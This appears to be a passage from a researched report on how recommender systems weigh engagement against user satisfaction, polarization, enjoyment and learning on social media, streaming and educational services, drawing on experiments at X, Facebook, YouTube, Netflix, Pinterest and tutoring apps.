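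Kleinberg and colleagues' simplified model assumes that the items in a session are much alike, that users correctly foresee how much they will benefit on average, and that past use does not change what they want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a feedback loop that the model omits, similar to the one behind popularity bias. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mainly to predict these reactions, and the items it selects then prompt more of them. Lerman offers this as a framework for research and reports no new data, but several recent experiments are relevant to it.

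### What users say about the posts they get

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's ranking chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see others like it.

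The researchers reported rating differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings usually vary. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. Overall, users rated tweets in the engagement-based feed 0.06 SD higher than tweets in the chronological feed. But they rated political tweets in the engagement-based feed 0.18 SD lower than political tweets in the chronological feed.

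Tweets in the engagement-based feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and by 0.75 SD among political tweets. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents were each 0.24 SD higher. After reading these tweets, users felt 0.17 SD worse about their opponents and slightly better about their own side. They also reported more happiness, as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

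Engagement ranking therefore looks like a weak but acceptable guide to what these users wanted in general, but a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated each tweet separately, at a single point in time. The chronological feed is also an imperfect benchmark, because the ranking had already influenced whom people followed.

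### Whether a different ranking changes people

Several experiments have looked for effects on affective polarization, which is hostility towards supporters of the other political party. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024 draft; final version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that changed the feeds of 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024. The researchers wrote a browser extension that sent each post to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension flagged posts that expressed at least four. It left feeds unchanged for three days. Then, for a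 week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

People who saw fewer flagged posts warmed towards the other party by 2.1 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), while people who saw more of them cooled by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). Northeastern University reports that the changes were about two degrees each way in the published version. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts also felt less angry, by 5 points out of 100, and less sad, by nearly 4. These changes in emotion did not show up in the survey after the experiment.

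Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and suggest that any effect would be small. Users who saw fewer flagged posts reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. These differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, they are large enough to matter to a platform.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested more rankings for longer. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to submit designs and chose three with the help of expert judges, then added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to apply these rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned each of the 9,386 participants to one of the five rankings or to a control group that saw the usual feeds.

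Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States in recent decades, so the change amounts to about two and a half years of the trend. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, which some people would not consider an improvement.

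The researchers had named ten primary outcomes in advance, so a single result at the usual 5% threshold could be luck. The finding is more believable because the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

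Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Still, the rise on X is evidence against the common assumption that a platform's own ranking already maximizes use, so that ranking for any other goal must reduce it.

However, the changes worsened users' reported experiences by 0.038 SD on an index that included learning something useful and seeing something upsetting. Most of the decline came from two rankings, one that added news from reliable sources and one that replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. Although the news ranking made users' experiences worse, it reduced polarization the most, by 0.044 SD.

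### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no effect on affective polarization. The study randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

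For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 40.9% of those who were switched held a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people used to it had no detectable effect on their opinions.

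Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Among those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, against 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who later turn the algorithm off keep the accounts they found through it, so their feeds never return to what they were. Lerman describes this kind of loop. A follow looks like a deliberate choice, and a platform will count it as evidence of what the user wants, even though the earlier ranking helped produce it.

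The political result needs some caution because it rests on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the study could not measure. The direction of the shift probably also depends on the platform and the period. X's ranked feed contained more conservative posts than its chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%) and nearly the same share of liberal posts, but engagement ranking on another service might favour the other side or neither.

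The algorithm had a much larger effect on the kinds of accounts people saw. News organizations' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feeds to 11.3% in the algorithmic ones, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3% and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%.

An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, also found that a chronological feed did not change polarization. These null results don't necessarily contradict the findings of Piccardi and Stray, because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps any hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved the hostile posts themselves. In the 2020 study, the chronological feed also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70%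 on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, partly because the standard ranking had been filtering such sources out. The evidence suggests that targeted changes such as moving hostile posts can reduce hostility a little, while turning off personalised ranking does not.

These experiments cannot settle how engagement ranking affects a whole society, because each changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. Nearly all the people who write the posts carried on as before. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, authors would adapt, and the effects could be much larger.

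### Quality signals and longer tests

The most common remedy is to add a quality score, which rates an item regardless of who is viewing it. Platforms get these scores from paid raters, models trained on those raters' judgements, or simple rules. Examples include trust ratings for news sources and scores that detect clickbait or copied material.

Using these scores usually lowers engagement at first. Many workshop participants reported that quality and predicted engagement conflict, most strongly for political and health content. But the loss may be temporary. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

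Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some quality terms, including those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. According to Cunningham and colleagues, tests that decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, so a normal test would have made removing the terms look beneficial.

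Longer tests would catch such mistakes. But a company would have to run many large experiments for months to learn which weights keep people coming back, and it could try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Longer tests also don't solve the problem in the Kleinberg model, where people keep returning as long as they gain anything at all.

In 2018 Facebook made its best-known attempt to choose a better kind of engagement, reweighting its feed towards "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and exchanges between friends. In one test, the change increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

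### Asking users

Surveys measure reflective preferences more directly, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding a prediction of whether users would call a political post "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

Such predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on how the survey is worded. People rarely give less than four out of five, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also try different questions until they find one that supports a decision they have already made. Several platforms said some of their surveys helped retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no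 clear public evidence for this.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's twenty or so tweets by stated preference, the new list was happier, less angry and less partisan. The drawback was that it became less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own party, while hostility towards the other party stayed about the same. People seem to dislike attacks on their own side more than attacks in general. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the list became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. They had very few tweets to choose from, so a platform with millions might get a different result.

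Surveys can also be useful without feeding into the ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a sample of users how satisfied they were with a session and comparing their answers with the session's length. If satisfaction keeps rising as sessions get longer, engagement is probably a reasonable guide for that kind of content. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. This comparison needs far fewer answers than training a model to predict satisfaction with every post.

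### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree. X's Community Notes chooses which notes to display this way. A 2020 study at Facebook found that comments popular with a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful and helpful than those popular with only one side.

For one ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a language model rated, from 1 to 5, how valuable and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each political post. The lower of the two ratings was the post's bridging score. The system replaced the political posts in a user's feed with posts that had a bridging score of at least 3. A post rated 3 for both groups would qualify, but one rated 5 for Republicans and 2 for Democrats would not, even though its average is higher.

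Two other rankings measured bridging by the style of a post instead of its audience. Both moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also moved down those containing insults or moral outrage.

Neither of the two rankings that relied only on bridging had a statistically significant effect on its own. The ranking that also penalized insults and outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 SD, without significantly worsening users' experiences. The differences between rankings were too small for Stray and colleagues to attribute the reduction to the penalty.

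The audience-based version also significantly reduced the time people spent on X, unlike the other four rankings. The researchers had not systematically checked the language model's guesses about Republicans and Democrats against the opinions of real ones. A platform with its own records could use actual reactions from both groups, but it would have to infer its users' politics and decide which divisions to bridge. A score based on the two parties can't help with a dispute that divides people within each party, and an accurate report can score poorly because one side dislikes what it says.

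## Entertainment services

In the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues, users liked the engagement-based feed slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. Engagement may therefore be a better goal where people come to be amused. Someone who watches a film knows whether they enjoyed it, and no expert can correct them as a doctor can correct a parent who trusts the garlic-oil page. A bad recommendation also does little harm, because a dull film wastes at most an evening and the viewer can pick something else tomorrow.

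Economists call films and songs experience goods because people find out what one is worth to them only by consuming it. When viewers click on a title, they are guessing that they will like it, while finishing the film or returning the next night is closer to a judgement. That judgement is only about enjoyment, not about what the viewer had meant to do with the evening or what the film led them to believe.

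### YouTube's changes of metric

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by total views on a single "Trending" page, which few people used. It then built personalised recommendations around clicks, but by 2011 it had learned that clicks can mislead. YouTube's blog gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and clicks on one video after another, only to find people in their bedrooms talking about the match. When YouTube added watch time as a signal for recommendations in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%.

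Watch time has a similar flaw, since people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it. YouTube therefore asks viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It predicts the ratings that viewers don't give, and checks its predictions against some real ratings it has held back.

Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube dated its "focus on satisfaction" to 2016 and had more recently adopted two further metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time". YouTube thus pursued satisfaction alongside time spent. On its current help pages, YouTube states two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction.

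### What personalisation adds at Netflix

A recommender system's effect on viewing is hard to measure because people might have watched the recommended titles anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, which first appeared in 2025, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the viewing that recommendations caused at Netflix from the viewing that would have happened without them. All six authors worked for Netflix as employees or contractors.

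Their model assumes that each user picks one title a day, or none. The appeal of title j to user i on day t is:

u_ijt = A_it · B_j + recommendation bonus + ε_ijt

A_it represents the user's tastes, which the model infers from everything they have watched. B_j represents the title's characteristics, which the model learns from people's choices instead of from genre or cast. The bonus depends on where the title appears on the homepage, and ε_ijt represents chance. The user picks the most appealing option, which may be to watch nothing. To separate the bonus from taste, the researchers used the random variation that Netflix adds to its recommendations so it can learn from the results.

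They fitted the model to 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million US users, who could choose from about 7,000 titles. They also ran a five-week experiment on eight groups of about a million users each, showing some kinds of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

The researchers then simulated three simpler systems. One recommended titles at random, another recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and the third used matrix factorization, a technique that was standard in about 2015 and summarizes each user and title as a short list of numbers. Engagement here means the probability that a user watches anything on a given day. The concentration index is the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing, so it would be 0.1 if ten titles were watched equally and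 1 if one title got all the viewing.

| Replacement system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Netflix's current system produces about 14% more engagement than recommending the hits to everyone would. Most of the gain comes from recommending each title to the right users. If an average user has a 1-in-1,000 chance of watching a typical title on a given day, the researchers estimate that recommending it would raise that to about 3 in 1,000. The users to whom Netflix does recommend it would have a chance of about 16 in 1,000 without the recommendation and about 30 in 1,000 with it. Moderately popular titles gain the most from this targeting, because almost everyone already likes the biggest hits, and the most obscure titles may appeal to too few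 people for the system to find them.

Zielnicki and colleagues decline to estimate how much better off the recommendations make viewers. Their bonus measures how much a recommendation changes what people choose, whatever the reason. It would be the same size whether someone discovered a film they came to love on the homepage or picked a passable one because it was easy to get to.

A live experiment on 8.5 million people comes a little closer to measuring enjoyment. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared Netflix subscribers whose recommender system was frozen for 60 days with others who received every improvement made in that time. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37%, plays by 0.62% and thumbs-up ratings by 0.57%, so viewers seem to have found more titles they liked. They don't seem to have liked the average title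 any better, since the share of plays that earned a thumbs-up was slightly smaller. This may be because people who watch more titles reach ones that suit them less.

### Early signs that people will return

If enjoyment brings people back, a service could aim for return visits. But these happen days or weeks later, and it is hard to tell which recommendation led to them. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs that users would return to Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins for ideas as well as amusement.

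The researchers took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict which of them would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% became that active. The predictions were only moderately accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the raw counts, people who clicked on more Pins seemed more likely to return. But when the researchers divided clicks by the number of Pins seen and compared the result with each user's own recent habits, more clicking predicted a lower chance of returning. The same reversal appeared for light contact with many subjects. Saving Pins, following a chain of related Pins and exploring several subjects in depth predicted a higher chance of returning under both methods.

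Wang and colleagues then added such signs to the ranking score. Rewarding Pins that led to later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, and the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. Another change penalized Pins that people were likely to open and abandon within a second. Overall results improved at first, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were becoming less active, so even a sensible proxy can fail for some users. Lowering the threshold to half a second for those users fixed the problem.

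Return visits are still a kind of engagement, and Pinterest judged these changes mainly by sessions, time spent and active users. A moreish feed, as described in Kleinberg's two-process model, could do well on all three measures.

### Autoplay that viewers regret

Netflix's autoplay feature starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned 76 regular users in the United States to keep autoplay on or turn it off for 10 to 17 days. Turning it off reduced viewing by an estimated 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by nearly 18 minutes. Before the study, participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day and 56 minutes a session. The effects are large, but the sample was small. Some participants also used Netflix to fall asleep, so autoplay probably added minutes that nobody watched.

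About half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience. A third planned to leave it off, including one who said that having to reach for the remote had made them notice they were on their third episode. Autoplay therefore suits some viewers and works against others, but watch time goes up for both. *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* (Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with 20 regular users, also found that Netflix's features encouraged people to watch more than they had planned.

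Regret may be a better measure of this problem than time. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) analyzed more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots and found that people felt most regret when they drifted from what they had picked up the phone to do, which happened in about 60% of sessions. Film viewers may drift less, since they usually set out to watch a film. The theoretical model in *Just One More Clip* also implies that longer videos are less addictive than short clips, because a passing temptation fades before a long video ends. Watch time is then a safer guide for a film service than for an endless feed of clips.

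Netflix could still use engagement but treat an episode as evidence of what a viewer likes only if the viewer chose to start it. It could also ask new subscribers whether they want autoplay, rather than turning it on for everyone, though US lawmakers have proposed banning autoplay for children.

### Everyone steered to the same hits

Engagement is a poor measure of whether a recommender is steering everyone to the same titles. In the Netflix simulations, matrix factorization lowered engagement by only 4% but concentrated viewing almost as much as showing everyone the most popular titles, so a team tracking only engagement could miss most of the change.

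Better predictions can still reduce sameness. In the 60-day experiment, Aridor and colleagues found that the concentration index fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing, although none of the improvements was designed to spread viewing more widely. They attribute this to weaker popularity bias, because a more accurate system relies less on recommending hits.

The gains went to titles between the top 5% and the bottom half of the catalogue. The bottom half gained almost nothing, because too few people watch those titles for the system to learn who would like them. A new or small service has the same problem with much more of its catalogue, so it has more reason to reserve some recommendations for titles it knows little about.

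### Comedy and drama that mislead

YouTube considers clicks, watch time and surveys good signals for music and entertainment, but acknowledges that people may also be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Viewers can tell whether a drama about doctors hiding a cancer cure is gripping without necessarily knowing whether such a cure exists.

YouTube's remedy is to have trained evaluators identify "borderline" videos, such as those claiming that orange juice cures cancer. A model extends their judgements to the whole site, and the recommender demotes the videos the model flags, even if viewers like them. YouTube says that after this began in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. It also says that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. The low average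 is only partly reassuring, because a personalised system is good at finding the few people who enjoy flat-earth videos.

Fiction needs a narrower rule, because a drama's plot is supposed to be invented. YouTube's evaluators consider whether a video is mainly satire. A film service could likewise check only what a title presents as fact, such as the medical claims in a documentary or a comedian's serious aside about vaccines. Netflix has about 7,000 titles, so people could review the doubtful ones individually, but YouTube has billions of videos and must rely on a model. Films that claim to tell a true story would still be difficult to judge.

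### Subscriptions and advertising

How well engagement tracks satisfaction also depends on whether subscribers or advertisers pay for the service. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues explain in *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021) that satisfied members are more likely to keep paying Netflix's monthly fee, which ties the company's revenue to their satisfaction. An extra hour of viewing earns nothing from a subscriber who would have stayed anyway. A service that sells advertising can show more advertisements in that hour, so it profits even if the viewer regrets watching.

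In the earlier example from the two-process model, a more moreish feed doubled the session from five items to ten and halved the user's benefit from 10 to 5. With one advertisement per item, a service would earn twice as much from the moreish feed, and users would still return because they gained something. If the service instead charged a fee equivalent to 6 units of benefit per session, users would pay for the original feed but cancel the moreish one.

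In practice, some subscribers keep paying for months after they lose interest. A subscription service also can't observe satisfaction directly. As Aridor and colleagues explain, Netflix optimizes for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for long-term retention, and its use of autoplay shows that a subscription service can also prolong viewing.

Advertisers sometimes give services a reason to improve their recommendations. Many refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so YouTube loses potential revenue when people watch them. But advertisers have much less reason to object to an otherwise harmless video that keeps someone up until two in the morning.

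Competition may not solve the problem. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2023) models services that can make themselves less worth joining but harder to stop using, and shows that more competition can lead them to do so. Many services now combine fees with advertising. In the model in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a general rise in advertising profitability leads such a service to invest less in content quality. Both results are theoretical, but they suggest that a service funded by advertising needs satisfaction surveys more than one funded by subscriptions, but has less commercial reason to act on the results when they conflict with watch time.

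## Educational services

Students take a lesson so that they can do something later, such as solve an equation or read a contract. When the lesson ends, they can only guess how much they will remember, whereas film viewers know at once whether they enjoyed a film. Students often guess wrong, so a recommender system that learns from their clicks, ratings and return visits will reproduce their mistakes.

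Order also matters more for lessons than for films, most of which people can watch in any sequence. A student who cannot solve linear equations will get little from a lesson on quadratic ones. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) explains that students usually need to complete some activities before others, so a learning service needs a map of which topics depend on which.

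Useful practice is often unpleasant as well. Psychologists call a difficulty desirable when it slows students down or causes more mistakes during practice but improves what they can do later. Recalling an answer from memory is harder than rereading it, and returning to a topic several times over a week is harder than covering it in one evening, but both usually make knowledge last longer. Students learn very little, though, from a problem they have no means of solving. A student abandoning an exercise is weaker evidence of a bad recommendation than a viewer abandoning a film, because the exercise may have been the one that would have taught the student most.

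### Feeling of learning and test results

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested how well students judge their own progress. They randomly split the students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups for two classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group had a lecture and the other had an active class. In the second, on fluids, the groups swapped. In the lectures, the instructor solved sample problems while the students followed along. In the active classes, students first tried the same problems in small groups, then the instructor showed them the same solutions. Both formats used the same slides and handouts.

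At the end of each class, the 149 students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. After active classes they scored 0.46 SD higher on the test than after lectures, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. A service that used these ratings to choose between the two would have picked the lectures.

The likely cause is fluency, meaning how smooth and easy to follow the teaching seems. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively reported 0.51 SD more learning, and once the analysis controlled for this, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, 15 of 17 students described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lectures, and all but one found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately.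 The feedback a recommender gets from beginners, who most need its guidance, may therefore be the least reliable.

The students took the test minutes after the class, so the experiment can't show how much they remembered a month later. The mismatch is also not universal. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a similar crossover trial, students felt they had learned more from the active sessions, perhaps because people with a degree and a year of medical school judge their learning better. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a pattern closer to Harvard's, though its comparison was not randomised. In classes with a lot of group work, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. A service can't know which way its own learners' ratings are biased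 without testing what they have learned.

### Help that raises practice scores

Performance during practice can be as misleading as ratings. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

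During practice, one set of classes had only their notes and textbook. A second set could also use "GPT Base", a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the average scores for students without a chatbot and the estimated effect of each chatbot, which together give these results out of 100:

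| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (+48%) | 26.7 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (+127%) | 31.7 (no detectable change) |

A system that chose the kind of help with the best practice scores would choose GPT Base over a textbook, although students learned less with GPT Base. It would also overrate GPT Tutor, which more than doubled practice scores without improving exam scores. Asking the students would not have exposed the problem, because those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

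The message students most often sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do clearly worse on exam problems where it had tended to make logical errors during practice, so Bastani and colleagues mainly blame students' copying answers instead of working through the problems themselves. Models now make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but students can still copy their answers.

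Answers on demand may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave a randomly chosen group of the 354 participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. This group did worse on the last three problems than the control group and was more likely to skip them, even though wrong answers carried no penalty.

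### From answers to an estimate of mastery

A service that aims for learning has to decide what people should be able to do, and link its lessons and tests to those outcomes. Askarbekuly and colleagues did this for NamazApp, an app that teaches beginners the Muslim prayer. They broke the goal of praying correctly into smaller outcomes, such as performing ablution, and recorded which quizzes and exercises test each one. A learner's mastery of an outcome is their best result on any item that tests it, and total mastery is the sum of these results across all outcomes.

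This measure is simple, but Askarbekuly and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to overstate how much people learn from the app. A learner who guesses repeatedly will eventually get a good result, and without a test at the start, the measure includes what people already knew.

Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, treats each answer as uncertain evidence instead. It estimates the probability L that a student has mastered a skill, and uses three other numbers:

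- The slip rate s is the chance that a student who has the skill answers wrongly.
- The guess rate g is the chance that a student who lacks it answers correctly.
- The learning rate t is the chance that a student who lacks the skill acquires it while working on one problem.

After a correct answer, the system first revises its estimate using Bayes' rule, then allows for the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

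L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)t

Suppose the starting estimate of mastery is 0.40, the slip rate 0.10, the guess rate 0.20 and the learning rate 0.15. A student could answer correctly by having the skill and not slipping (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36) or by lacking it and guessing (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). If the answer is correct, the probability of mastery is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. A student who still lacks the skill has a 15% chance of learning it at this step, which raises the estimate to about 0.79. A second correct answer would raise it to 0.95, a common threshold for moving on. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have fallen to 0.08, then risen to 0.22 after applying the learning rate.

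Copying can make the estimate wrong. Suppose students who lack the skill use a chatbot and answer correctly 90% of the time, as often as students who have it. A correct answer is then no evidence of skill, and the estimate should stay at 0.40. If the service still assumes a guess rate of 0.20, it will record rapid progress that the students did not make.

Rismanchian, Uzun and Matayoshi found signs of this on ALEKS, an online mathematics service (*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, 2026). They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to enter into one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on the word problems fell by 26.9%. The difference between the two kinds of problem disappeared when students were supervised, so the students had probably not just become faster at mathematics.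 A service that ranks by learning therefore needs at least some tests that students take without help.

An educational recommender also needs tests that students can't pass by memorizing the practice problems, and some tests given weeks after the practice. Standard knowledge tracing has no term for forgetting, so if it estimates a 0.95 probability that a student knows a skill, that estimate will still be 0.95 after a summer without practice.

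### Choosing the next problem

An estimate of mastery becomes a recommendation when the system compares what a student would gain from each possible problem. Before the student answers, the expected gain in mastery from one problem is (1 − L)t, averaged over right and wrong answers. The following hypothetical student has three skills to work on, all with a learning rate of 0.15:

| Skill | Estimated mastery | Prerequisites mastered | Expected gain |
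|---|---|---|---|
| Adding fractions | 0.79 | Yes | 0.03 |
| Linear equations | 0.40 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Quadratic equations | 0.10 | No | 0.135 |

The formula alone would choose quadratic equations, because the student knows least about them. But people learn a skill more slowly when they haven't mastered what comes before it, and the formula doesn't account for this. With a constraint that excludes topics with missing prerequisites, the system chooses linear equations instead.

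The system must then choose how hard a problem to set. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor, run by the education charity CK-12, that estimates each student's ability and tries to select questions that match it. After each question, the tutor uses the student's first answer to update the estimate and selects the next one.

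*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version built to teach Python. Students rarely write a working program on the first attempt, often because of a small slip such as a missing bracket, so standard knowledge tracing would have rated them as never mastering anything. The new system instead estimates where each student started, how fast they learn and how far they can get. It does this partly by using a language model to assess how many serious attempts a student needed and whether they asked a chatbot for explanations or only for answers.

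To pick the next problem, the system simulates many possible sequences across four levels of difficulty, finds the one that should leave the student performing best, and assigns only the first problem in that sequence. It repeats the process after recording the student's result. The system can therefore assign a hard problem now because it should help the student perform better later, which ranking by predicted engagement would not do.

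### What engagement contributes

A student who quits learns nothing more from the service, so engagement has some value as a means to learning. In *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, Agrawal, Athey, Kanodia and Palikot (2022) worked with Freadom, an app in which Indian children aged 3 to 12 read short illustrated stories in English, to measure how much personalisation can increase engagement. For two weeks in the summer of 2021, they replaced the editors' choice of stories in one section of the app with personalised recommendations for a random group of users. All the users in the experiment had already interacted with at least 60 stories.

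The researchers counted a finished story as 1, an unfinished one as 0.5, and a click on the description as 0.3. By this measure, use of the personalised section rose by about 60% and use of the whole app by 14%, so the children were not just moving from one section to another. Children with unusual tastes gained most, because editors choose stories for the typical reader. The amounts were small, however, with average reading time across the app for the whole fortnight rising from about 12.7 minutes to 15.2.

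Agrawal and colleagues state that the trial did not measure learning, and they could not tell whether the extra minutes replaced time spent on a game or on another lesson. Engagement is probably a better proxy for learning in this app than in an algebra course, because reading stories is itself reading practice and the order of the stories matters less. But rewarding a system for finished stories could lead it to recommend easy ones. The quizzes that come with most Freadom stories could help check for this.

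*A Multi-Objective E-learning Recommender System at Mandarine Academy*, presented by Hafsa, Wattebled and colleagues in 2022, describes a system that tries to balance several goals. Mandarine Academy is a French company that trains employees to use office software. The system scores a list of ten videos on five objectives: how similar the videos are to what the user has watched, how varied they are, how new and little-viewed they are, how accurately the system predicts the user's ratings, and whether it puts the best matches first.

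These objectives conflict, so the system looks for lists where any improvement on one objective would make another worse. Managers then choose among these lists by setting weights with sliders. Hafsa and colleagues tested the system only on past data and measured how well it found good compromises between the five objectives.

Hafsa and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five objectives is learning. Adding more objectives doesn't help much if they all leave out the service's purpose. The "ratings" come from the share of each video that a user watched, on the assumption that longer viewing means more interest and satisfaction. An employee who finds the right spreadsheet formula in the first minute and goes back to work would therefore count as uninterested.

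### Trials that measured both use and learning

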